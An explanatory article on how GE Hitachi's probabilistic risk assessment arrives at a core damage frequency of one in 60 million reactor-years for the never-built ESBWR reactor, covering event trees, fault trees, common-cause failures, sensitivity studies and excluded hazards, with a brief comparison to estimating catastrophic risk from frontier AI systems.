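# The ESBWR's core damage frequency of one in 60 million reactor-years, and what probabilistic risk assessment can support for new AI systems

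## What does one core damage event per 60 million reactor-years mean?

The Economic Simplified Boiling Water Reactor (ESBWR) is a large nuclear power plant design from GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified it in 2014, but nobody has built one. Its developers calculated that an accident serious enough to damage the fuel should happen about once in 60 million years of operation, which is unusually rare for a reactor design. They used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, use the failure probabilities of the parts involved to estimate how often each should occur, and add up those estimates.

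On its product page for the reactor, GE Vernova, the company that took over General Electric's energy businesses, gives a core damage frequency of 1.7×10⁻⁸ per year and calls it "the absolute lowest of any advanced reactor design". The less rounded value is 1.65×10⁻⁸. It appears in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, the chapter of the regulator's safety review that deals with the designers' calculation. Dividing one by the frequency gives the average interval between events:

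1 ÷ (1.65×10⁻⁸ per year) ≈ 60.6 million years

The company's wording has varied more than the number. When the NRC certified the design, GE Hitachi (2014) called the ESBWR "the world's safest reactor", and Power Magazine's *NRC Certifies GE Hitachi ESBWR Design* reported that the company based the claim on core damage frequency. A July 2025 fact sheet, GE Vernova's *ESBWR passive safety*, makes the narrower claim that the ESBWR has the lowest core damage frequency of any "Generation III or III+" reactor, the industry's label for the advanced designs that followed most of today's plants. Both claims rest on comparisons of calculated frequencies, because the ESBWR has no accident record to compare.

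### What the figure counts

The core is the part of a reactor that holds the fuel. In a boiling water reactor, it consists of bundles of thin metal tubes packed with uranium pellets, standing in water inside a steel vessel. Heat from splitting uranium atoms boils the water, and the steam drives a turbine. Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying, and at first they still give off several per cent of the reactor's full power as heat. Much of reactor safety involves removing this decay heat for days after shutdown.

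If the water boils off and nothing replaces it, the tubes overheat and the fuel can eventually melt. In a PRA, "core damage" begins before the fuel melts. The ESBWR's designers simulated accidents on a computer and counted the core as safe if the tubes' metal, called cladding, stayed below 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C) at its hottest point, a limit the NRC accepted. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel overheats past such a limit.

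A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The unit lets analysts pool experience across plants. The world's present fleet of roughly 400 reactors accumulates about 400 reactor-years every calendar year. If all 400 were ESBWRs and the figure were right, core damage would occur somewhere in the fleet about once in 150,000 years. A single ESBWR that ran for 60 years would have about a one-in-a-million chance of core damage.

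Core damage is also not the same event as a release of radioactivity, since a sealed containment building surrounds the reactor vessel. PRAs separate the stages into three levels:

- Level 1 runs from the first disturbance to core damage, and its main result is the CDF.
- Level 2 follows the accident from the damaged core to the containment and estimates how much radioactive material gets out, and when.
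- Level 3 estimates what the release does to people and property beyond the plant, in injuries, deaths and economic losses.

The ESBWR's core damage frequency of one in 60 million reactor-years is a Level 1 result. At Level 2, the designers estimate the frequency of a large release at 1.4×10⁻⁹ per reactor-year for the same class of accidents, or about one in 700 million reactor-years. In their model, roughly one core damage accident in twelve would therefore lead to a large release.

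These numbers are so low largely because of how the plant moves water. Most boiling water reactors use pumps to drive water through the core. The ESBWR relies on natural circulation, in which hot water and steam rise and cooler water sinks, and its designers strengthened this flow with a taller vessel and a shorter core. Emergency cooling doesn't need pumps either. When the normal route for removing heat is unavailable, steam rises into four heat exchangers in pools above the vessel, condenses there and runs back down. If a pipe breaks and the vessel loses water, valves open to lower the pressure, and water flows in by gravity from elevated pools. Engineers call these safety systems passive, although several of the valves still have to open. For the first 72 hours, the systems need neither AC power nor an operator, because batteries run the valves and instruments. After that, somebody has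 to refill the pools, and the plant has a diesel-driven pump for this. GE Vernova advertises more than seven days of cooling without AC power or human action, but the NRC's evaluation uses 72 hours.

The figure of 1.65×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year covers accidents that begin with a fault in the plant's own systems while the reactor is producing power, such as a relief valve that sticks open, a broken pipe or a loss of the pumps that feed water to the vessel. By convention it also includes a loss of power from the grid. It excludes fires, floods, high winds, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown.

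Within that scope, the ESBWR's CDF is far below the usual reference points. The NRC's goal for new designs is a CDF below 1×10⁻⁴ per year and a large release frequency below 1×10⁻⁶ per year. Comparable CDFs for most existing US boiling water reactors are between 1×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁴ per year.

| Core damage frequency | Reactor-years per event | Average gap in a fleet of 400 | Chance for one reactor over 60 years |
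|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ (NRC goal; top of the range for existing plants) | 10,000 | 25 years | 0.6% |
| 1×10⁻⁶ (bottom of the range for existing plants) | 1 million | 2,500 years | 0.006% |
| 1.65×10⁻⁸ (ESBWR) | 60.6 million | 150,000 years | 0.0001% |

The ESBWR's figure is about 6,000 times lower than the goal and between 60 and 6,000 times lower than the figures for existing plants. Those figures are also calculated, and they are fairly old, since they come from plant-by-plant studies that the NRC summarised in 1997. However, the existing plants have years of operation to compare with their calculations.

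### Frequency and degree of belief

Someone who gives a core damage frequency of 1.65×10⁻⁸ may be describing how reactors behave, or how confident the evidence should make us. The standard definition of risk in the nuclear field has room for both. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed it in 1981, and the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to a study of the Fukushima accident, adopts it as a working definition. To state a risk, on this view, is to say what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be:

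R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

Each Sᵢ is a scenario, Lᵢ its likelihood and Xᵢ its consequence. The small c stands for "complete", meaning that the set has to contain all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. One entry for the ESBWR is roughly as follows. A relief valve opens when it should not, the control rods shut the reactor down, high-pressure water injection fails, and the system that should lower the pressure also fails (S). In the designers' model, this sequence accounts for about a tenth of the total CDF, or once in some 600 million reactor-years (L). The result is a damaged core (X). The CDF is the sum of the likelihoods of all the scenarios that end in core damage.

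Read as a long-run frequency, the total implies that if a million ESBWRs each ran for 60 years, accumulating 60 million reactor-years, about one core would be damaged. This could be checked by counting, but no such fleet exists. The National Research Council allows the observations behind a frequency to include "something as abstract as a thought experiment". The ESBWR as a whole plant has only a thought experiment behind its frequency, although many of its parts resemble ones with real failure records.

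If the number is read as a degree of belief, it expresses how strongly the available evidence supports expecting an accident. The National Research Council uses "frequency" for the rate of accidents and "probability" for the credibility of that rate. Analysts often combine the two by setting out a range of possible accident rates and attaching a weight to each, a format they call "probability of frequency".

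The distinction has large practical effects when the rate is tiny. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the ESBWR's true rate is 1.65×10⁻⁸, but allows a 1% chance that the analysis missed something and the true rate is 1×10⁻⁴, no better than the NRC's goal. Her overall probability of core damage in a given year of operation is

0.99 × (1.65×10⁻⁸) + 0.01 × (1×10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.02×10⁻⁶

That is about 60 times the designers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong. The inputs are invented, but whenever a calculated rate is very low, a small chance of such an error can matter more than the rate itself. Someone who finds no error in the PRA can still reasonably decline to bet at odds of 60 million to one.

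How to validate the figure also depends on which reading is used. A frequency is right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes, and in principle enough reactor operation would show which. We would instead judge a degree of belief by how well the evidence its holder had supported it. A single accident, or a century without one, should change that belief but would not refute it outright.

Neither reading turns "once in 60 million years" into a forecast of when an accident will happen. The simplest model treats accidents as arriving at random at a steady average rate λ, so that the chance of getting through t reactor-years without one is e^(−λt). At λ = 1.65×10⁻⁸, the chance of reaching 60.6 million reactor-years with no core damage is e⁻¹, or 37%. There is an even chance that the first accident comes within 42 million reactor-years. Each year carries the same small risk as every other,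 including the first, and a long accident-free stretch does not make an accident "due". (The steady rate is an idealisation. Real equipment wears out and real crews learn.)

If the first ESBWR had a core damage accident in its first year, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the model was wrong than that an event with a chance of about one in 60 million had occurred. The accident would not logically contradict the figure, since the model does not rule it out.

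### Certified and never built

GE Hitachi applied for certification on 24 August 2005. The NRC's staff published its safety evaluation in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima accident, and then spent part of the next three years on further questions about the steam dryer, which keeps moisture from damaging the turbine. The NRC (2014) approved the design on 16 September 2014, and the rule took effect on 14 November, according to the NRC's *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor Design Certification* (2014). A power company that wants to build a certified design doesn't have to argue its safety again and only has to address questions specific to the site. Certification lasts 40 years, according to the NRC's *Design Certification Renewal Application Review* for an older GE reactor, so the ESBWR's would last into 2054.

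Two American utilities obtained licences for ESBWRs, but neither has built one. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists DTE Electric's licence for Fermi 3 in Michigan, issued on 1 May 2015, and Virginia Electric and Power's licence for North Anna 3, issued on 2 June 2017. When the design was certified, there was also talk of plants abroad, including several at Kovvada in India, but none of those has been built either.

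As of December 2026, GE Vernova still promotes the ESBWR, but the reactor it is getting built is the smaller, 300-megawatt BWRX-300. Both use natural circulation and passive safety systems, and World Nuclear News' *GE Vernova, Hitachi explore Southeast Asia market for BWRX-300* describes the BWRX-300 as drawing on the ESBWR's design and licensing basis. Canada's regulator licensed construction of the first unit at Darlington, Ontario, in April 2025. In March 2026, Ontario Power Generation applied for permission to operate it, and the regulator was still reviewing the application in late September, according to GE Vernova's *NRC issues first U.S. construction permit for a BWRX-300 small modular reactor* (2026). The Canadian project will total 1.2 gigawatts. On 3 December, Howland (2026) reported in *GE Vernova sees 5-10 year window for getting SMR costs down* that only about 10% of the project's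 costs so far came from factory production.

Once the Darlington reactor starts, a design closely related to the ESBWR, the BWRX-300, will begin to build an operating record. It is debatable how much that record would tell us about the ESBWR, since the BWRX-300 has a fifth of the output and its own risk assessment. That assessment, GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.6* (2025), states a core damage goal of 10⁻⁶ per year, about 60 times the ESBWR's calculated frequency. The goal is an upper limit, however, and the BWRX-300's calculated frequency can be well below it.

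The ESBWR has zero reactor-years of operation so far, so its own record cannot confirm the claimed rate of one core damage event per 60 million reactor-years. A similar gap between a very small number and a very short history would face anyone who estimated the yearly probability of catastrophe from a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, together with the tools and safeguards its developer deploys with it. What would validate such a number, for the reactor or for the AI system?

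## How is the figure calculated?

GE Hitachi's analysts calculated the figure of 1.65×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year from the yearly frequency of each possible accident on a list. Because no ESBWR was operating, they had to estimate these frequencies from the failure rates of parts such as valves, pumps and batteries, and from rates of human error. The complete calculation fills about 11,500 pages, judging by the file lengths in the NRC's catalogue entry for it, *NEDO-33201, Revision 6, ESBWR Design Certification Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2010). The chapters of an earlier revision follow the order of the calculation: initiating events, accident sequences, systems, failure data, human reliability and then the core damage frequency.

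### Initiating events

An initiating event is the disturbance that starts an accident scenario. The analysts began with a catalogue of initiating events at operating US reactors and, according to the NRC, adapted it where the ESBWR has different or new systems. They grouped events that make the plant respond in the same way, so that one model could cover each group. They then estimated a yearly frequency for each group, mostly from the records of existing plants.

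GE Hitachi's *ESBWR Design Control Document* (2010) describes two main families of events that can start an accident. Transients disrupt the plant's operation without breaking a pipe. They include a loss of grid power, a loss of feedwater (the water that replaces the steam going to the turbine) and a relief valve that opens when it should not. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the vessel loses water.

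The analysts sorted pipe breaks by size, by location and by whether the pipe carries water or steam. A bigger break is not always worse, because emergency water can flow in by gravity only once the pressure in the vessel is low, and a large break lowers the pressure by itself. After a small or medium break, valves have to open to lower it. But the pumps serving the control rod drives, which can push water into the vessel even at full pressure, can keep up with a small water leak.

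### Event trees

For each group of initiating events, the analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety function can succeed or fail. GE Hitachi lists 23 event trees, including six for accidents in which the control rods don't go in.

The tree for a stuck-open relief valve is one example. The valve lets steam out of the vessel when the pressure gets too high. If it opens by mistake and stays open, the vessel loses steam, and the plant indirectly loses its isolation condensers, the heat exchangers above the vessel that would normally remove the heat. That leaves two ways to keep the core covered. Pumps can inject water at high pressure, or the plant can open more valves to lower the pressure and then let in water from low-pressure sources. The simplified branches are as follows.

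| Control rods | High-pressure injection | Depressurisation | Low-pressure injection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | Works | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe |
| Go in | Fails | Works | Works | Core safe |
| Go in | Fails | Works | Fails | Core damage |
| Go in | Fails | Fails | Cannot help | Core damage |
| Stay out | – | – | – | Continues in another tree |

Each path from left to right is an accident sequence. Both paths that end in core damage are among the most important in the real assessment.

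Analysts define "works" with a success criterion, which is the minimum equipment that must operate for the function to count as successful. The ESBWR's PRA requires four of the eight depressurisation valves to open, three of the four isolation condensers to operate, and two of the eight valves that let in water from the elevated pools to open. The plant's ordinary safety analysis requires seven of the eight for both sets of valves. When GE Hitachi varied the number of depressurisation valves in simulations, three were enough, so the PRA's criterion of four leaves one valve to spare.

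Engineers simulate each type of accident outside the PRA and use the results to decide which branches of the tree apply. Rick Wachowiak, who presented for GE, explained this at a December 2006 meeting on an early version of the assessment, after Graham Wallis, one of the outside experts, asked how the water level was determined in a PRA (transcript, NRC *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee*, 2006). A core that comes within a few degrees of the temperature limit counts as safe, just like one that stays underwater throughout.

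### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

An event tree needs a probability at every branch. Nobody has a record of how often the ESBWR's high-pressure injection fails, but there are records for pumps, valves and power supplies. A fault tree uses those records to estimate the probability that the whole system fails. It starts from the system's failure and breaks it down, using AND and OR logic, into smaller failures for which there are data.

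Take an invented injection system with two pumps, A and B, either of which can do the job. Each pump has its own valve, which someone may have left closed, and both pumps draw on the same power supply. Write P for a pump failure, V for a closed valve and E for a dead power supply. The system fails if

(P_A or V_A or E) and (P_B or V_B or E)

Multiplying this out and dropping the redundant terms leaves five combinations:

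E, or P_A·P_B, or P_A·V_B, or V_A·P_B, or V_A·V_B

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to bring the system down and includes only the failures needed to do so. If a dead power supply is enough on its own, a dead power supply together with a failed pump isn't a minimal cut set, because the pump doesn't need to fail.

Now suppose that a pump fails on 1% of demands, a valve is in the wrong position 2% of the time, and the power supply fails on 0.1% of demands. These numbers are invented too. The probability that the system fails is then about

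0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.0019

or one in 500. (Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because two cut sets can occur at once, but with numbers this small the error is negligible.) The power supply is the most reliable part of the system, yet it accounts for more than half of the failures, because both pumps depend on it.

GE Hitachi built trees like this for all of the ESBWR's safety systems and for several ordinary systems that could help in an accident. They cover equipment that doesn't start, stops after starting, or is out of service for testing or maintenance. They also cover human errors made before the accident, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, and during it.

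### From one sequence to the total

The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure that follows:

f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(failure 1 | initiating event) × P(failure 2 | initiating event, failure 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Adding up the sequences that end in core damage gives the CDF:

CDF = f(sequence 1) + f(sequence 2) + f(sequence 3) + …

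The calculation below is an example for the sequence in which a relief valve sticks open and then high-pressure injection and depressurisation both fail. All the values are invented, and the second comes from the fault tree above.

| Event | Invented value |
|---|---|
| A relief valve sticks open | 0.02 per year |
| High-pressure injection fails, given the stuck valve | 0.002 |
| Automatic depressurisation fails, given both of the above | 0.0005 |
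| The operators don't open the valves by hand, given all of the above | 0.05 |

0.02 × 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 1×10⁻⁹ per year

The control rods nearly always go in, so that factor is close to 1 and can be left out. None of the other numbers is remarkable. For example, the valve sticks once in 50 years, and the operators fail one time in 20. But the product of all the factors is one accident in a billion years, close to the real assessment's 1.65×10⁻⁹ for the corresponding sequence.

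The result is only valid if each probability really is conditional on the failures before it. Suppose that the power supply feeding the two injection pumps also powers the automatic depressurisation signal. If it dies, high-pressure injection and automatic depressurisation fail together, and only the operators are left:

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1×10⁻⁶ per year

The sequence is now 1,000 times more frequent, although no component has become less reliable. An analyst who calculated the two systems' failure probabilities separately and multiplied them would have missed the increase.

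GE Hitachi's software guards against this kind of mistake by linking the fault trees for a whole sequence into a single logical expression before solving it. A power supply that appears in two trees has the same label in both, so the software counts its failure as one event. The solution is a list of minimal cut sets, each consisting of an initiating event and the further failures needed for core damage. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the failure probabilities in each cut set, then adding the results, gives the CDF.

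Linking catches only the dependences that somebody has put into the model. At the 2006 meeting, the chairman, George Apostolakis, went through a cut set from the early version of the PRA, which had a total CDF of 2.9×10⁻⁸. The cut set's frequency, 2 or 3×10⁻¹⁰ per year, was the product of five numbers. Two of them were the chances that people had left two valves in the wrong position, which would disable the control rod drive pumps. GE had put each at 0.048 and multiplied them as if they were unrelated, giving 0.0023.

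Apostolakis objected that such errors are usually connected. If the same crew sets both valves from the same procedure, a mistake on the first makes a mistake on the second more likely. If the first mistake made the second 50% likely, the probability of both would be 0.024, ten times GE's value. This pair of errors also appeared in most of the leading cut sets. Wachowiak believed that his team had checked for this but couldn't recall the justification, and Apostolakis doubted that the total would change much. By then GE had already added water to the isolation condensers so that they no longer depended on the two pumps. This redesign removed the sequence that had made up more than half of the CDF.

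A linked model of an entire plant contains far too many combinations of failures to list, so the software discards every cut set below some cutoff frequency, a step known as truncation. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, for example, each discarded cut set would contribute less than about a sixteen-millionth of the ESBWR's total. One such omission is harmless, but a million discarded cut sets just under the cutoff would add up to 10⁻⁹ per year, or 6% of the total. Analysts can check for this by lowering the cutoff until the total stops changing, though this check can't detect accidents that were never in the model.

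### Common-cause failure

The eight depressurisation valves show why truncation removes so much. They are squib valves, which an explosive charge opens once and for good. Since four must open, the system fails when five or more stay shut. Suppose that each valve fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the others. There are 56 ways to choose five valves from eight, so

P(five or more fail) ≈ 56 × (10⁻³)⁵ = 5.6×10⁻¹⁴

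That is one chance in 18 trillion. In the stuck-valve sequence, any particular set of five failed valves would have a frequency of around 10⁻²⁰ per year, far below the cutoff. If valves really failed independently, a designer could reach almost any level of safety by adding a few more.

Identical valves can fail for the same reason. In a common-cause failure, several redundant components fail because of one shared fault, such as a design error, a bad batch or a maintenance mistake. Said Abdel-Khalik, another member of the 2006 subcommittee, cited a service bulletin in which Bell Helicopter warned owners of three models that, for about eight months, a supplier had provided the wrong explosive charge for every inflation valve in an emergency kit. He pointed out that GE would also buy its charges from a supplier. Wachowiak replied that plants would test samples and avoid filling all the valves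 from the same batch.

GE Hitachi estimated the probability of such failures with the multiple Greek letter method. It starts from Q, the total probability that one particular valve fails, and splits this up according to how many other valves fail with it:

- β is the chance that the cause of the failure also disables at least one more valve.
- γ is the chance that a cause which has disabled at least two valves disables at least a third.
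- δ is the chance that a cause which has disabled at least three disables at least a fourth, and so on through the group.

For a group of m valves, the probability of a shared failure that disables one particular set of k valves, and no others, is

Q_k = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_k × (1 − ρ_{k+1}) × Q ÷ C(m−1, k−1)

Here ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = β, ρ₃ = γ, ρ₄ = δ and so on, with ρ_{m+1} = 0. C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k−1 valves, and dividing by it splits the probability equally among the possible sets.

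For eight valves, let Q be 0.001 as before, and take the invented values β = 0.1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and 0.9 for the fifth valve. To keep the example short, assume that any cause that disables five valves disables all eight, so the last three letters equal 1. Then

Q₈ = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 3.6×10⁻⁵

This is about 640 million times the probability of five independent failures. The invented letters happen to give the same common-cause probability that Abdel-Khalik quoted from GE's early PRA for its squib valves. He thought that value seemed "a little too low".

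Common-cause failures also reduce the benefit of more reliable parts. If each valve became ten times more reliable, the probability of five independent failures would fall 100,000-fold, but the common-cause probability would fall only tenfold, assuming that the Greek letters stayed the same. GE's early results matched the common-cause case. Wachowiak told the subcommittee that a tenfold increase in the squib valves' failure rate raised the CDF about tenfold.

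The choice of method seems to matter less than the values that go into it. GE used the alpha factor method before switching to the Greek letter method, mainly because it found the latter easier to work with in its software. Apostolakis recalculated one of GE's common-cause probabilities with the Greek letter method and got roughly the same number. The NRC considered the method especially suitable for the ESBWR, which has groups of up to eight similar components.

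In the final assessment, the common-cause failures that contribute most to the CDF involve:

- the control rods, which may fail to go in
- check valves and squib valves in the gravity-driven cooling system
- the software in the control systems
- squib valves in the backup system that shuts the reactor down by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons

To see how much common-cause failures contribute to the CDF, GE Hitachi removed all of them from the model and ran it again. The CDF fell about 1,000-fold, which would put it near 1.65×10⁻¹¹ per year, or one accident in 60 billion reactor-years.

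About 99.9% of the ESBWR's calculated risk therefore comes from cut sets that contain at least one common-cause failure, and the rest comes from accidents made up entirely of unrelated failures. Nearly all of the figure depends on estimates of how often components that should fail separately will fail together. Such joint failures are much harder to observe than the failure of a single pump or valve because they happen far less often.

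### The leading accident sequences

The ten largest sequences, simplified in the table, make up about 65% of the CDF. The last column is the overall interval of 60.6 million years divided by each sequence's share.

| What starts it | What then fails | Share of CDF | Average interval (reactor-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient | Control rods; boron injection | 13% | 470 million |
| Relief valve opens by mistake | High-pressure injection; low-pressure injection | 10% | 600 million |
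| Relief valve opens by mistake | High-pressure injection; depressurisation | 10% | 600 million |
| Medium break in a water pipe (two sequences) | Low-pressure injection | 5% each | 1.2 billion each |
| Medium break in a water pipe | Depressurisation | 5% | 1.2 billion |
| General transient | Control rods; a relief valve sticks open; control of the water level | 5% | 1.2 billion |
| Small break in a steam pipe | Low-pressure injection; control rod drive pumps | 4% | 1.5 billion |
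| Small break in a water pipe | Low-pressure injection; control rod drive pumps | 4% | 1.5 billion |
| Loss of grid power | Isolation condensers; depressurisation; control rod drive pumps | 4% | 1.5 billion |

Accidents that start with a transient contribute about 59% of the core damage frequency. Of that 59%, relief valves that open by mistake account for 22 percentage points, general transients for 19 and losses of grid power for 10. Pipe breaks inside the containment contribute about 39%, and breaks outside it less than 2%.

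The share from pipe breaks is partly a side effect of other safety features. When a break raises the pressure in the space around the vessel, the plant is designed to shut off feedwater automatically. If water also collects below the vessel, the plant shuts off the control rod drive pumps too. These shutoffs remove two sources of water that could have kept the core covered. Large breaks don't appear in the table. Wachowiak said in 2006 that the ESBWR handles steam-pipe breaks easily because they leave the vessel at low pressure, so water can flow in by gravity.

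GE Hitachi stresses that no single common-cause failure is enough to damage the core in these sequences, because several safety functions have to fail. This also applies to the medium breaks, although the table lists only one failure for each. The break itself has already led the plant to shut off feedwater, and "low-pressure injection" includes both the gravity-driven flow and the pumps that back it up. Depressurisation has two sets of valves, the squib valves and the relief valves.

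This layering makes the total so low. If one common-cause failure with a probability of 3.6×10⁻⁵ could damage the core after a disturbance that happens once a year, that scenario alone would have a frequency of 3.6×10⁻⁵ per year, about 2,000 times the ESBWR's entire CDF. To reach 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, the model has to multiply this frequency by the probability of at least one more failure, and the product is only right if the model includes whatever could cause both failures.

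Control systems are the obvious place to look for such a link, because they send signals to many safety functions. In the design that Wachowiak presented, each of the main safety control systems had four identical channels in four corners of the building, with barriers against fire and flood between them. Because the barriers would not help if all four channels contained the same software error, GE added a separate backup control system from a different manufacturer, which can trigger most of the same safety functions. Apostolakis noted that most failures of digital control systems seem to come from faulty requirements or specifications. A second manufacturer protects against the first one's mistakes, but both systems could fail together if GE gave both manufacturers the same wrong requirement.

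## How far does the figure move, and what does it leave out?

If both manufacturers worked from the same wrong requirement, the ESBWR's true core damage frequency would be higher than 1.65×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, and the calculation would not reveal it. GE Hitachi could test many of its other assumptions by changing one at a time and rerunning the model, which analysts call a sensitivity study. The NRC lists the results, some only in words.

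| Assumption changed | Effect on the CDF |
|---|---|
| All accumulators (tanks of compressed gas that drive valves) fail | 100-fold increase |
| No credit for systems outside the "safety-related" category | Almost 100-fold increase |
| All human actions fail, or all succeed | Less than 100-fold change |
| Squib valves in key systems fail twice as often | "Substantial increase" |
| Vacuum breakers (pressure-equalising valves in the containment) fail ten times as often | About 10% increase |
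| Pipe breaks happen twice as often | Small increase |
| Six groups of components fail ten times as often | Little or no change |

The figure hardly depends on the reliability of most individual parts, and depends much more on things that many parts share. It falls 1,000-fold when common-cause failures are excluded, which also suggests this.

The second row matters most for a reactor known for passive safety. Safety-related systems are those a plant's ordinary safety analysis relies on, and in the ESBWR they are mostly passive. The diesel generators, the feedwater pumps and the backup control system from a second manufacturer are not safety-related. If none of this equipment worked, the CDF would approach 1.65×10⁻⁶, or one accident in about 600,000 reactor-years. Restoring the backup control system alone would lower the CDF by roughly a factor of ten.

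The effect is larger for accidents that start with a fire or a flood inside the plant, which the headline figure excludes. With only the safety-related systems working, the CDF from fires rises about 4,000-fold to 5.1×10⁻⁵ per year, and the CDF from floods rises about 14,000-fold to 9.4×10⁻⁵. Both are still within the NRC's goal of 1×10⁻⁴, but their large release frequencies exceed the goal of 1×10⁻⁶ by factors of about 40 and 90. These cases are deliberately extreme, since nobody expects all the backup equipment to fail at once. Still, the ESBWR's core damage frequency of one in 60 million reactor-years depends on more than the passive systems. The NRC therefore put some of the backup equipment under extra oversight, and when the calculation includes that equipment, both CDFs fall below 5×10⁻⁷.

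A study that changes one assumption can also understate the effect of several errors in the same direction. If three probabilities in an accident sequence are each estimated at a third of their true values, the sequence is 27 times more frequent than calculated.

The total has changed little. It was 2.9×10⁻⁸ in the early version from 2006, about 2×10⁻⁸ in the third revision and 1.65×10⁻⁸ in the final one. This stability is weak evidence that the figure is right, because GE was managing the design to keep it low. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards ESBWR Subcommittee* (2009), Rick Wachowiak said in November 2009 that a design change that took the CDF to 4×10⁻⁸ might have been acceptable, but one that raised it tenfold would "absolutely not" have been.

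His main example began with a question from the NRC's staff. GE had assumed that the grid would fail after a pipe break, which would stop the feedwater pumps. If the power stayed on, the pumps would keep adding water and could raise the pressure in the containment. Shutting off every pump would have satisfied the ordinary safety rules but removed the backups that keep the CDF low. GE's designers and risk analysts went back and forth over a solution that would satisfy the rules and keep the CDF low.

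### Uncertainty in the inputs

Sensitivity studies show how much an input affects the CDF, but not how likely the input is to be wrong. To account for that uncertainty, analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a value from each distribution, calculate the CDF and repeat the process thousands of times. They usually report the mean of the results with the 5th and 95th percentiles. The NRC gives no such range in its discussion of the 1.65×10⁻⁸ figure, and relies instead on the sensitivity studies and a comparison of the design with existing plants.

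As an invented example of a range, suppose the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for failure rates, with a mean of 1.65×10⁻⁸ and a 95th percentile ten times the median. The median is then 6.2×10⁻⁹, and 90% of the results lie between 6.2×10⁻¹⁰ and 6.2×10⁻⁸, or one accident every 16 million to 1.6 billion reactor-years. Even the pessimistic end is about 1,600 times better than the NRC's goal.

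Analysts also have to draw inputs together when they estimate them from the same data. If the failure rates of two identical valves come from the same data, for example, any error affects both rates. Under the distribution above, the average of the squared rate is about seven times the square of the average rate. Analysts who drew the two rates separately would therefore underestimate how often both valves fail, even if the valves failed independently.

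The range covers only uncertainty about numbers already in the model, but the model's structure can also be wrong. Gravity and natural circulation drive water much more weakly than pumps do, and the NRC's staff noted that the uncertainty in these forces can be as large as the forces themselves. Some sequences that the PRA counts as safe might therefore end in core damage. GE responded by running more simulations and comparing two computer programs, which behaved similarly, and the NRC accepted this.

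Nor does the range cover scenarios that nobody thought to include. Analysts call this doubt completeness uncertainty.

### Fires, storms, earthquakes and shutdown

Some omissions from the headline figure are deliberate, and GE Hitachi calculated most of them separately. The NRC gives the following core damage frequencies per year. The last row shows simple sums of the NRC's values.

| Cause of the accident | Reactor at power | Reactor shut down |
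|---|---|---|
| Faults in the plant's systems | 1.65×10⁻⁸ (the headline figure) | 1.7×10⁻⁸ |
| Fire | 1.25×10⁻⁸ | 9.6×10⁻⁹ |
| Flooding inside the plant | 3.3×10⁻⁹ | 5.2×10⁻⁹ |
| High winds | about 9×10⁻⁹ | 4.0×10⁻⁸ |
| Earthquakes | No estimate | No estimate |
| Sum without earthquakes | 4.1×10⁻⁸ | 7.2×10⁻⁸ |

The two columns add up to about 1.1×10⁻⁷ per year, or one core damage accident in roughly nine million reactor-years, which is seven times the headline frequency. GE puts the large release frequency for all at-power accidents at 4.7×10⁻⁹ and the chance that the containment fails after core damage at about 0.11. Dividing the first by the second gives a CDF of about 4.3×10⁻⁸, which agrees with the at-power sum.

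GE objects that such totals aren't meaningful, because it calculated some of the parts more pessimistically than others. For fires, floods and winds, it used bounding analyses, meant to give an upper limit. For example, nobody had yet decided where the cables would run, so GE assumed that any fire would destroy everything in its area and that nobody would put it out. For hurricanes, it used the record of plants in Florida, Louisiana and North Carolina, which implies a strike about once in 13 years. An inland plant would face far fewer, although the NRC's staff thought a few coastal sites might face more.

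The objection has some merit, but the headline figure still doesn't measure the whole plant's risk. The NRC's staff consider it legitimate to add the results for high winds and for plant faults during shutdown. Adding only those gives about 8×10⁻⁸, or one accident in 12 million reactor-years.

The risk of core damage from plant faults is about 30 times higher per hour during shutdown than at other times. GE assumed a refuelling outage of 548 hours every two years, about 3% of the time, and plant faults contribute about as much to the CDF in those hours as in the rest of the two years. One reason is that safety depends more on people during shutdown. If a pipe breaks below the top of the fuel, workers have to close two hatches so that water can collect around the vessel and cover the core. GE assumed a 10% chance that they would fail if they had 90 minutes and a 1% chance if they had six hours.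 Raising both probabilities to 50% increases the shutdown CDF from plant faults about 20-fold, and if every recovery action by the operators fails, it rises about 350-fold.

The containment may also be open during an outage, so GE counted every core damage accident during shutdown as a large release. Adding these accidents to the at-power releases gives a large release frequency of about 7.7×10⁻⁸, about 55 times the 1.4×10⁻⁹ for plant faults at power. The total is still about one-thirteenth of the NRC's limit, but the ESBWR's advantage on large releases is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

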